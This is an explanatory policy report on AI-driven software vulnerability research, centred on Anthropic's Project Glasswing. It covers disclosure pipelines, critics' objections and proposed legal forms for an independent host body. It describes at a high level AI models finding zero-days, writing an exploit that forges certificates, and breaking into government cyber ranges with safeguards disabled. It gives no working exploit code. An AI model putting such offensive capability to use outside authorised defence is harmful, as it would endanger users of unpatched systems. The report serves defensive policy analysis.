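# Independent bodies for large-scale AI vulnerability research: forms, precedents and governance

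## AI vulnerability research and the suggestion of an independent host

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use to make a system do something it should not allow. For decades it was slow work done by a small number of specialists. During 2026 AI models took over much of the searching, and the companies that build the models ran the largest searches. In April 2026 one of those companies, the US developer Anthropic, suggested in a single sentence that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the work. It remains an open question what such a body would do, who would let it use the strongest models, who would pay for it and who would check it.

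### Flaws, fixes and the people responsible

Any large program contains bugs, most of which do little harm. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it, for example to crash a machine remotely or read private data. An exploit is the code or series of steps that does this. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to write a patch.

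Much of the software at issue is open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and build it into something else. Each project has maintainers, often unpaid, who are responsible for the code and decide which changes go in. Programmers call the original project "upstream" of everything that copies from it. When a maintainer fixes a flaw upstream, every phone maker or hospital supplier that built the old code into a product still has to adopt the new version.

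The industry gives known vulnerabilities CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers so that a vendor and a customer can be sure they mean the same flaw. GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source code, issues security advisories with its own identifiers, and one flaw may have both. Neither identifier proves that a fix exists, and some maintainers ship fixes without publishing an advisory, so CVE counts are at best a rough guide to how much repair work is done.

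### The path of one flaw

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was in how wolfSSL checked certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. The model wrote an exploit that could forge these certificates. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

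A model first produces only a candidate, either a crash or a hypothesis about a weakness. The candidate then goes through triage. In Anthropic's process, the company or one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The report goes privately to the maintainers, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This begins a period of secrecy called the embargo. The maintainers then design a patch, which took two weeks on average for the more serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, and release a new version. Users have to install it, and often nobody can make them. The finder publishes the details last, because they help attackers target anyone who has not yet updated. By convention, the finder waits 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one arrives sooner.

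The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check what a finder says it has found. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from documents. A hash does not reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text matches what the company committed to earlier, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains.

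Anthropic also publishes a count for each stage of its open-source scanning. The totals for 2 November 2026 fall steeply from discovery to repair.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

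Reviewers had worked through about one candidate in six. They confirmed 94% of those, including flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The remaining candidates may be confirmed at a lower rate. The models also tend to overrate severity. As of May, outside reviewers and Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%. Maintainers received 3,225 reports that outside reviewers had not checked, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings.

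About one report in eight had led to a patch, though commentators dispute how to count the fixes. Patches take time, and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic attributed part of the low number in May to an overloaded system. Several maintainers had told the company they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

### What AI changed

Two years ago this queue would have been much shorter, because models could not find enough vulnerabilities to fill it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

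Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, so results on software in everyday use are stronger evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later Mythos Preview had found thousands. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually strong security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

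Models have kept getting better at finding vulnerabilities since then, including models from other developers. The security company Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges in the "Hard" class, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the harder "Elite" class.

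Maintainers first had to deal with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, which led Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, to end its paid reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026. By spring the reports had become good, but there were far too many of them. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) found that the team behind the cryptographic library OpenSSL used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, and was receiving roughly 70 by August. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws and reporting them separately. Some of this duplication results from the embargo, because when researchers keep a finding private, as good practice requires, others can't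 know that the work is already done.

Attackers can gain from the same progress. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, measures it with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The institute reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. The institute later built harder ranges, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in.

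The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network. According to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

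The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking into a network also takes a different mix of skills from reading source code for flaws, so the result is only indirect evidence about vulnerability research. It is more directly relevant to the embargo, because if an attack costs a few hundred dollars and takes less than a day, the weeks between finding a flaw and installing its patch are more dangerous than they used to be.

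### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded to this danger by giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before models of similar strength became common. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

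Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits let their holders run Anthropic's models without paying, which helps them find flaws and can help them write patches. Only the donations could pay maintainers or hire human reviewers, who are in short supply.

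By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also said it would shift its own support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them. A further $35 million for open-source security followed in August, again in credits.

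In October Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic considers the partners' total an undercount because it surveyed only some of them. Outsiders have little means of checking that total, since the public ledger covers only the open-source scans. The same article cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had exploited two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing.

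The same October announcement in effect turned the partners' membership of a joint project into a grade of customer access. Anthropic moved them into its Cyber Verification Program, under which vetted security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards. Glasswing members went into the highest of its three tiers, Specialized Access, which is meant for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets an approved organisation name up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government, and it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

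OpenAI has programmes of its own: Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak and Patch the Planet.

### The suggestion and what it leaves open

Near the end of the April announcement, Anthropic wrote that in the medium term "an independent, third-party body" might be "the ideal home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects". It specified only that the body should be able to bring together private and public organisations.

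This description could fit a charity, an intergovernmental agency or a company owned jointly by several AI developers. Anthropic gave no date and named nobody to set the body up. It did not say how the body would be funded, whether it would run models itself or only sort reports sent in by others, or whether it could oblige a developer to supply a model or a vendor to issue a fix. It is also unclear what work would be handed over, because Glasswing's partners search their own code, much of it private, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. An outside body could take over the open-source scanning fairly easily, but a bank might be less willing to let it see the weaknesses in the bank's own systems.

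Anthropic did not repeat the suggestion in its updates of May, June or August. It came nearest in June, when it mentioned discussions with third parties about a large increase in the reviewing and patching of open-source flaws. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) listed two coordination efforts among those Anthropic supports: Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs, and Gold Eagle, which the US government runs. It did not present either as the body Anthropic had suggested. In October, Anthropic introduced the tiered programme and OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that sends maintainers findings without human review. It runs both itself. Its public statements are consistent either with waiting for others to take the lead or with having given the idea lower priority.

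### Four senses of independence

People use "independent" to mean at least four things. A body is independent in ownership if no AI developer owns it, appoints its leaders or can close it down. It is independent in funding if it could survive the loss of any one funder. It is independent in its decisions if it chooses for itself what to scan, which findings to prioritise and whom to tell. It is independent in publication if it can release its results, including embarrassing ones, without permission from a funder or founder.

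In practice, a body can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. The six firms that triage Anthropic's findings are separate companies, so they have the first kind, but they have much less of the third because Anthropic engages them and gives them the findings to review. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and announces its own results, but its Zero Energy test required a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off, which only OpenAI could provide. Anthropic's ledger limits the company's freedom to rewrite a finding later, but Anthropic still decides which findings to enter. A new body with its own charter, a dozen funders and the freedom to publish could still need one company's consent for every scan.

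## Arguments for and against taking the work out of one developer's hands

A new body would cost money and take months to set up, so the case for one depends on what goes wrong when AI developers run the work themselves. Critics of Project Glasswing have pointed to several problems, but only some of them require independence to solve. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other developers sent all their findings through a joint office that they owned and controlled, it could merge duplicate reports and give maintainers a single contact without being independent of them. Problems that such an office could solve are reasons for developers to coordinate, but only those it would leave unsolved are reasons for an independent host.

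### The developer sells the model

Anthropic sells the models it uses to find flaws. A seller gains when customers think its product is uniquely powerful, and customers who fear attack are more willing to pay for it. Anthropic also decides which findings to announce and how to describe the danger, so outsiders cannot be sure whether a given decision serves defenders or sales. An organisation with nothing to sell should make these decisions instead.

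Anthropic has a documented commercial interest in Glasswing. Once their free credits ran out, participants were to pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic also used its May progress report to promote Claude Security, a scanning tool for its business customers. Ross Kelly, in ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model*, noted that the company was approaching a possible stock-market listing. He added that the backing of so many large firms could give it leverage over the US government, with which it was in dispute.

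The security technologist Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, although he thought the underlying danger was real. He pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models, though finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack.

Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reached a similar view after Mythos Preview scanned cURL. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 176,000 lines of code, and cURL's security team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, including Aisle's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the earlier tools had already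 found the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledged, and few programs have been tested as much as cURL.

In Anthropic's defence, a company interested only in sales would probably not have kept its best model from most of its customers. Paulo Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) described the restricted release as a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. According to a summary on the market-news site AllMind, the article covered both safety and money, noting that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched and that Anthropic would charge a premium for access. But a cautious company and a company trying to build demand might both choose an invite-only release at a high price. Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's actions which motive it had, so the conflict of interest matters even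 if the company acted in good faith.

### Who gets protected first

A head start like Glasswing's protects only the organisations that have the model, so whoever grants access also decides which hospitals, banks and software projects will be safer for the next few months. In April, Anthropic made that decision, giving the model to a group that Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) called "handpicked". OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, so the issue is not limited to one company. On this argument, a body answerable to more than one developer should choose who gets access, using published criteria.

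Stenberg was among those who objected. *Project Glasswing: What It Means for Cybersecurity* (Johnston, 2026) reports his complaint that the initial group left out many critical projects that the internet depends on. His own project, which he estimates has more than twenty billion installations, is a fair example. Access for open-source projects went through the Linux Foundation. Its head, Jim Zemlin, presented the programme in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) as a way to give maintainers advanced AI. Alpha-Omega, one of the foundation's projects, offered Stenberg the model, and he signed a contract. On 24 April he wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that access was still delayed. Someone who already had the model then ran the scan for him, and the report arrived on 6 May.

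This episode only partly supports the complaint. Stenberg did not say what caused the delay, and a nonprofit intermediary was handling the applications, so an independent host might have been just as slow.

Anthropic also had a reasonable case for starting with large vendors. A fix to an operating system or browser from Apple, Google or Microsoft reaches huge numbers of people who never used the model. Nobody expected the head start to last, either. Johnston cites Rich Mogull of the research firm IANS, who argued that adversaries would reach similar capability, so a selection process lasting several months could have used up much of the advantage. That argument was strongest in April and is weaker for a programme in its eighth month, which has had time to agree criteria with outsiders.

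### The developer reports its own results

Governments, funders and software companies need to know how many flaws the models find, and how many prove real, before they can decide what to spend on repair. Anthropic supplies most of these figures for its own programme, and outsiders can check few of them. Anthropic also has a stake in how successful the programme looks, so the argument is that someone without such a stake should produce them. Kelly made a related point in ITPro in April, writing that nobody could establish independent benchmarks while so few organisations had access.

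The number of vulnerabilities in a batch of reports to cURL depended heavily on who was counting. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers accepted five of them, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

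Of these reports, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic reported in May that 90.6% of the serious findings checked by then were valid. The samples are very different, since OSS Scanner's reports go out without human review, the scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and cURL had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. But a reader who sees only a percentage cannot know which definition it uses.

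There are sources besides Anthropic, however. Mozilla counted its own Firefox repairs, the AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and maintainers can publish unflattering results, as Stenberg did. Anthropic has also released unflattering figures about itself, estimating in May that it had disclosed 530 serious flaws and that maintainers had patched only 75. That candour makes deliberate distortion less likely, but it is voluntary, and outsiders still can't see what the company has left out.

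### Many finders, one inbox

Finders who use similar tools and cannot see each other's reports report the same flaws to maintainers, as Torvalds complained in May. A single body that received every report could merge the duplicates before maintainers see them.

The kernel security team reports in the new kernel documentation, excerpted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, that several researchers using AI find the same bugs at once, "often on the same day". Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, argued in *The Hardest Fork* for a single trusted group that would send vetted reports upstream, in place of "a dozen competing groups filing noisy tickets". Chainguard has an interest in this proposal because it launched Athena, one of the candidates for the role. By September Poireault could list five new industry initiatives for open-source security, all announced within about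 two months, so the number of would-be coordinators was growing too.

Torvalds instead responded to the flood of AI-generated reports by arguing that if several people can find a bug with the same tool, an attacker probably can too, so keeping it secret achieves little. The kernel project now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...*. cURL made a similar change on 26 October for low- and medium-severity flaws. Stenberg said over 90% of past submissions were below high severity.

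Handling flaws in public should reduce duplicates without a new institution. It also gives attackers slightly more time before users have a fix, which Stenberg accepted as unavoidable. cURL still handles high and critical flaws in private, and a clearinghouse would be most useful for those.

Even then, merging the searches as well as the reports would be a mistake. cURL's experience suggests that several finders catch more bugs than one would. After other AI tools had prompted at least 200 bug fixes, Mythos Preview still found about twenty more, and OSS Scanner later found dozens. A host that replaced the rival programmes with one of its own could miss flaws they would have caught. It would also have no control over independent researchers. Stenberg thought that if cURL had not asked for Anthropic's scan, someone else would probably have found the same 45 problems and reported them separately.

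### If the company's priorities change

A developer can withdraw the scans, credits or reviewers that maintainers rely on. Anthropic has said only that it intends to keep scanning open-source code "for some time", and companies do change their plans. On this argument, maintainers could more safely rely on a body whose charter committed it to the work.

If Anthropic lost interest, scanning would probably be the part least at risk, because other developers have strong models and would go on searching. The backlog is more at risk because, at the start of November, Anthropic held roughly 28,000 candidate vulnerabilities that it had not reported to maintainers and that no outside firm had reviewed. Nobody else would know what they were.

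But a charter does not guarantee continuity. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme that pays people for reporting flaws in open-source software, had paused its payouts by April, and Stenberg thought the growing volume of reports had contributed. A charter would not prevent government intervention either. In June the United States imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version with added safeguards, and Anthropic complied, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. A host that used the same models would presumably have faced the same restrictions.

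### What a new body would cost

Anthropic has the models, the computing power and the people who know how to get results from them. Glasswing produced thousands of findings in its first seven weeks, while a new organisation might take that long to hire a director. A new organisation would also be another place where an attacker could steal details of unpatched flaws.

These advantages mostly concern the search, though, and Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching, where a developer has less of an advantage. Stenberg observed that very few people who report flaws help to fix them. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models had found vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix. A host could leave the scanning to developers and take over once a model has flagged a possible flaw. The extra handover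 would still take some time, and any delay carries some risk while a flaw is unpatched.

The Internet Governance Project has doubts about central coordination itself. In June its researcher Brenden Kuerbis criticised two remedies popular in Washington, a federal clearinghouse and renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government began building the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. The act, which protected companies from liability when they shared threat data, expired in 2025.

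Kuerbis's main evidence was the automated system the government ran under that law. Participation had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. A single private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Organisations often ignored the data because it lacked the context they needed to act on it safely. Kuerbis preferred decentralised disclosure, in which developers give strong models directly to the organisations that run and maintain software. He thought these organisations have the strongest reason to protect their systems and know best whether a patch will break something else.

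This poor record applies only partly to vulnerability reports. The federal system distributed threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious servers, to everyone who connected to it. A vulnerability report goes to a particular maintainer, often with code that reproduces the problem, so missing context is less of a problem. Kuerbis was also arguing against government control, and much of his criticism would not apply to a nonprofit host. He objected to officials helping to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, but Glasswing, which he held up as a model, also depends on someone choosing partners. The Internet Governance Project itself thinks that Glasswing's "club governance structure needs to evolve".

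### Which problems need independence

A joint office owned by the developers could handle duplicates about as well as an independent one, because that job depends on most finders using the office and maintainers recognising its messages. Maintainers may not care much who owns it. cURL willingly joined OSS Scanner knowing that Anthropic ran it, and although Stenberg has said the project may reconsider its participation, his reason is that the findings are trivial.

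The argument from continuity is less clear-cut. A joint office would survive the departure of one developer, though probably not a general loss of interest. An independent body would be just as vulnerable if its funders lost interest, so continuity depends more on secure funding than on ownership.

The conflict of interest would remain, because the office would still belong to companies that sell the models and share an interest in making AI scanning look indispensable. They could favour their own customers when giving out access, and outsiders would have little more reason to trust their figures than Anthropic's now. The arguments from commercial interest, early access and self-reporting therefore still apply.

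Some of these concerns could be addressed without moving the work. An auditor who could read the embargoed reports and publish without permission would address most of the complaint about self-reporting, and an outside panel could set the criteria for access. The case for having an independent body direct the searches rests on a narrower concern, that a developer's commercial interests will influence what it scans and announces.

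## Legal forms and mandates that have been proposed

Proposals for large-scale vulnerability work differ most in what the responsible body would do: find flaws, coordinate reports between finders and maintainers, write fixes, or rewrite old code to eliminate a whole class of flaw. The detailed plans all come from the United States and propose federal funding. Two date from August 2025, eight months before Anthropic suggested an independent host.

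### Rewriting old code

C and C++ programmers manage memory by hand, and a small mistake can let an attacker read private data or run code. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that such mistakes cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs. Translating even a moderately sized program into Rust used to take several person-years. Bradley and Sastry want AI to do most of the translation, starting with libraries that many products depend on and few people maintain. They aim to have 100 million lines translated before 2030.

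A focused research organisation, a nonprofit that pursues one technical goal and then closes, would do the work. Such organisations typically close after four to seven years, according to *AI security via formal methods*. Bradley and Sastry budget about $98 million over five years, including about $70 million for a staff of 43, $10 million for grants to maintainers and only $5 million for AI usage. They ask the government for $50–75 million and hope technology companies will supply 30–40% of the total.

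The staffing plan includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each would have to approve more than 5,000 lines every working day, so nearly all the assurance would have to come from automated tests that compare the old and new versions. Relying on such tests this heavily was bold in 2025 and is more reasonable now, though they can miss the rare inputs that attackers look for.

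Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident. The assumed exploitation rate is close to the two in 300 that VulnCheck's Garrity found for flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, although that sample is small and the flaws were recent.

A bigger doubt is whether anyone would switch to the new libraries. Maintainers who do not know Rust may not want to look after a translation, and the old version stays in every product whose manufacturer does not replace it. Bradley and Sastry point to Android, where the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years. But Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, so Android is weaker evidence for translating old code.

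### Paying others to find and repair flaws

*Operation Patchlight* (2025) would fund existing organisations instead of creating a new one. It proposes $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years from government, philanthropy and industry. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that also published *The Great Refactor*.

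Nonprofits that secure open-source code, such as Alpha-Omega, would receive $1.4 billion of this, most of it in 2027. They would run AI models on critical projects, generate patches and pay people to check the results. The other $1 billion would fund AI tools that help hospitals, utilities and similar organisations install patches. IFP reports that critical security updates for hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to apply, so finding flaws faster would by itself do little to protect hospitals. IFP also wants AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap model use for five years.

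IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, the collection that contains both plans, still lists them as proposals. Companies have since provided part of what Brundage wanted. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised access, which the company aims to see used within six months. Nonprofits have received far less cash than the $300 million Patchlight budgeted for such groups in 2026. AWS announced early that year that it and four other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would give $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation.

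Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, liked Patchlight but wanted to pay hackers as well as defenders. His *Operation Floodlight* proposes a national bug bounty. The government would pay for any serious, reproducible flaw in US critical infrastructure, whereas ordinary bounties cover only systems that their owners have entered.

Researchers would report to a central office, probably run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or a partner. Its staff would confirm each flaw, find the system's owner, coordinate disclosure, track the repair and pay the researcher. Rewards would be $1,000 to $2,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 to $5,000 for a critical one. Thacker suggests a pilot in a few sectors such as healthcare and water, with a budget of $25 million to $500 million, and sets no end date. Many of the systems belong to private companies that never agreed to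 a test, so the researchers would need legal protection, which Thacker calls "the hard part".

A bounty makes more sense for a water utility's neglected website than for open-source code, where maintainers already receive too many reports. Even so, a $25 million pilot that spent everything on top-rate rewards would pay for 5,000 critical reports, many of them for organisations with no security staff. Thacker makes repair grants optional, and without them the scheme could leave many owners knowing about flaws they can't fix.

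### A national centre for testing models

The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, published a plan for a much larger public institution with a different job. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, into "CAISI+". CAISI+ would check whether new models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would warn the President of urgent threats.

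The proposed body would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with about $10 million a year for CAISI in mid-2025. Congress would authorise it for five years, with an outside review after three. Set-up and five years at the full running cost would total between about $0.5 billion and just over $1 billion.

CAISI+ would study AI models, not find or fix flaws in widely used software. But it would have a computing facility secure enough to hold a leading model's weights, the numbers set during training. A host body running such models on its own machines would need a similar facility.

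### Proposals since Glasswing

Several groups have responded to Glasswing without designing the single host Anthropic described. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* approves of the programme's basic design but objects that nothing obliges the next developer to do the same.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, comes closest to an answer. It divides the work among three kinds of organisation. The government would run a clearinghouse that sets priorities and shares guidance, a role that Gold Eagle has begun to fill. A new federally funded research centre would handle data about security breaches and could also "coordinate researchers and vulnerability patches". An existing or new nonprofit would pool expertise and provide continuing funds for open-source projects. The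 report does not give a cost or a time limit for the research centre or the nonprofit.

IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes putting a hub for information about AI risks in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. That might help federal agencies share warnings quickly, but an open-source maintainer in another country would find it hard to trust the hub with an unpatched flaw.

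None of these plans does much for a small organisation that never installs updates. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) proposes volunteers and shared service centres to help schools, rural utilities and food banks in person. It cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. Providing this in-person help is a fifth job, which a host body could neglect even if it did the other four well.

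### Why one body may not suit every mandate

The table shows which work each proposal would carry out or pay for.

| Proposal | Finding flaws | Coordinating reports | Writing fixes | Rewriting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Refactor | No | No | No | Yes |
| Operation Patchlight | Yes, through nonprofits | Partly, by contacting maintainers | Yes, through nonprofits | No |
| Operation Floodlight | Yes, through bounties | Yes | Optional grants | No |
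| CAISI+ | No | No | No | No |
| CSIS plan | Mostly left to companies and system owners | Yes | Partly, through shared patches and technical help | No |

Finding vulnerabilities and coordinating reports of them are conflicting jobs. A finder should search widely and accept some false alarms, and its funders will probably judge it by how much it finds. A coordinator has to limit what reaches maintainers, so it must merge or reject much of what finders send. If one organisation did both, its staff would have to decide whether a rival's report should go ahead of their own. Rival finders might then stop sending reports. Floodlight would avoid this problem because its central office would do no searching.

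Writing fixes requires people who know the particular program. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, but those companies are free to change their own code. An outside body has to persuade a maintainer to accept its patch, and a bad patch, like the one OSS Scanner suggested to cURL, can do harm. To reduce that risk, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) pairs the company's models with human experts, including engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who review the findings and help with repairs.

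Writing fixes takes a lot of labour. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have announced Project Lightwell, a company-run effort with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers. A host with a few dozen staff could write fixes for only a small number of important projects.

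Rewriting code needs much less secrecy than coordinating vulnerability reports, because engineers can translate a library without knowing where its flaws are. They can work in public and stop when they have finished. A coordinator keeps receiving new reports, and if it closed, it would have to pass its reports of unpatched flaws to someone else. A focused research organisation therefore suits The Great Refactor but would be a poor choice for a permanent clearinghouse.

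### What each legal form allows

A charity serves a public purpose and has no owners. A trade association serves the shared interests of its members, usually companies in the same industry. A focused research organisation is usually, in legal terms, a charity or a project inside one. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a research institution that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract with a government agency. A government agency is part of the state, and a treaty body belongs to the countries that sign an agreement to create it. The table gives the main rules for each form, using US law for all but the treaty body.

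| Form | Funding | Secrecy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Tax-deductible gifts and grants; may not pay profits to insiders or mainly benefit private interests | May keep reports private; must publish basic accounts | A board, which founders may have the right to appoint |
| Trade association | Mostly members' dues; may not pay profits to members | May share reports with members only, within competition law | Usually a board that members elect |
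| Focused research organisation | As for a charity, usually for a fixed term | As for a charity | As for a charity, plus any conditions funders attach |
| FFRDC | Mostly federal; may not compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts | May hold classified and company data; must open its affairs to its sponsor | The operator manages it; the agency sets its goals and reviews it at least every five years |
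| Government agency | Money from Congress; private gifts only where a law allows them | May classify information; must answer public-records requests, with exemptions | Officials who answer to the President and Congress |
| Treaty body | Mostly contributions from member states | Often immune from demands by national courts | Member states |

If Glasswing's successor were a charity, it could scan open-source code that anyone may use, but under the rule about private benefit it would risk its charitable status if it mainly searched the private systems of the banks and technology companies that fund it. A trade association could do that for its members. The Linux Foundation, which runs Akrites, is a trade association in this sense, although much of its work also benefits the public.

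AI developers may donate to charities, so charitable status does not make a body independent of them. Fathom, a charity, chooses to refuse money from all corporations. A new group can also start inside an existing nonprofit, which is called fiscal sponsorship. ADMIN Magazine's *Rust Innovation Lab Launched* describes how the Rust Foundation does this for Rustls, a memory-safe library for encrypted connections, and provides legal and administrative support. Fiscal sponsorship saves months of paperwork, but the sponsor keeps legal responsibility and therefore makes the final decisions.

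Supporters of FFRDCs and supporters of focused research organisations both claim independence as an advantage. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* focuses mainly on independence from companies. It favours an FFRDC for AI research because an FFRDC would be free of commercial interests and could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap. Bradley and Sastry also want some distance from government. They rejected both an FFRDC and a government team because they wanted more freedom to hire, raise private money and change direction as AI improved.

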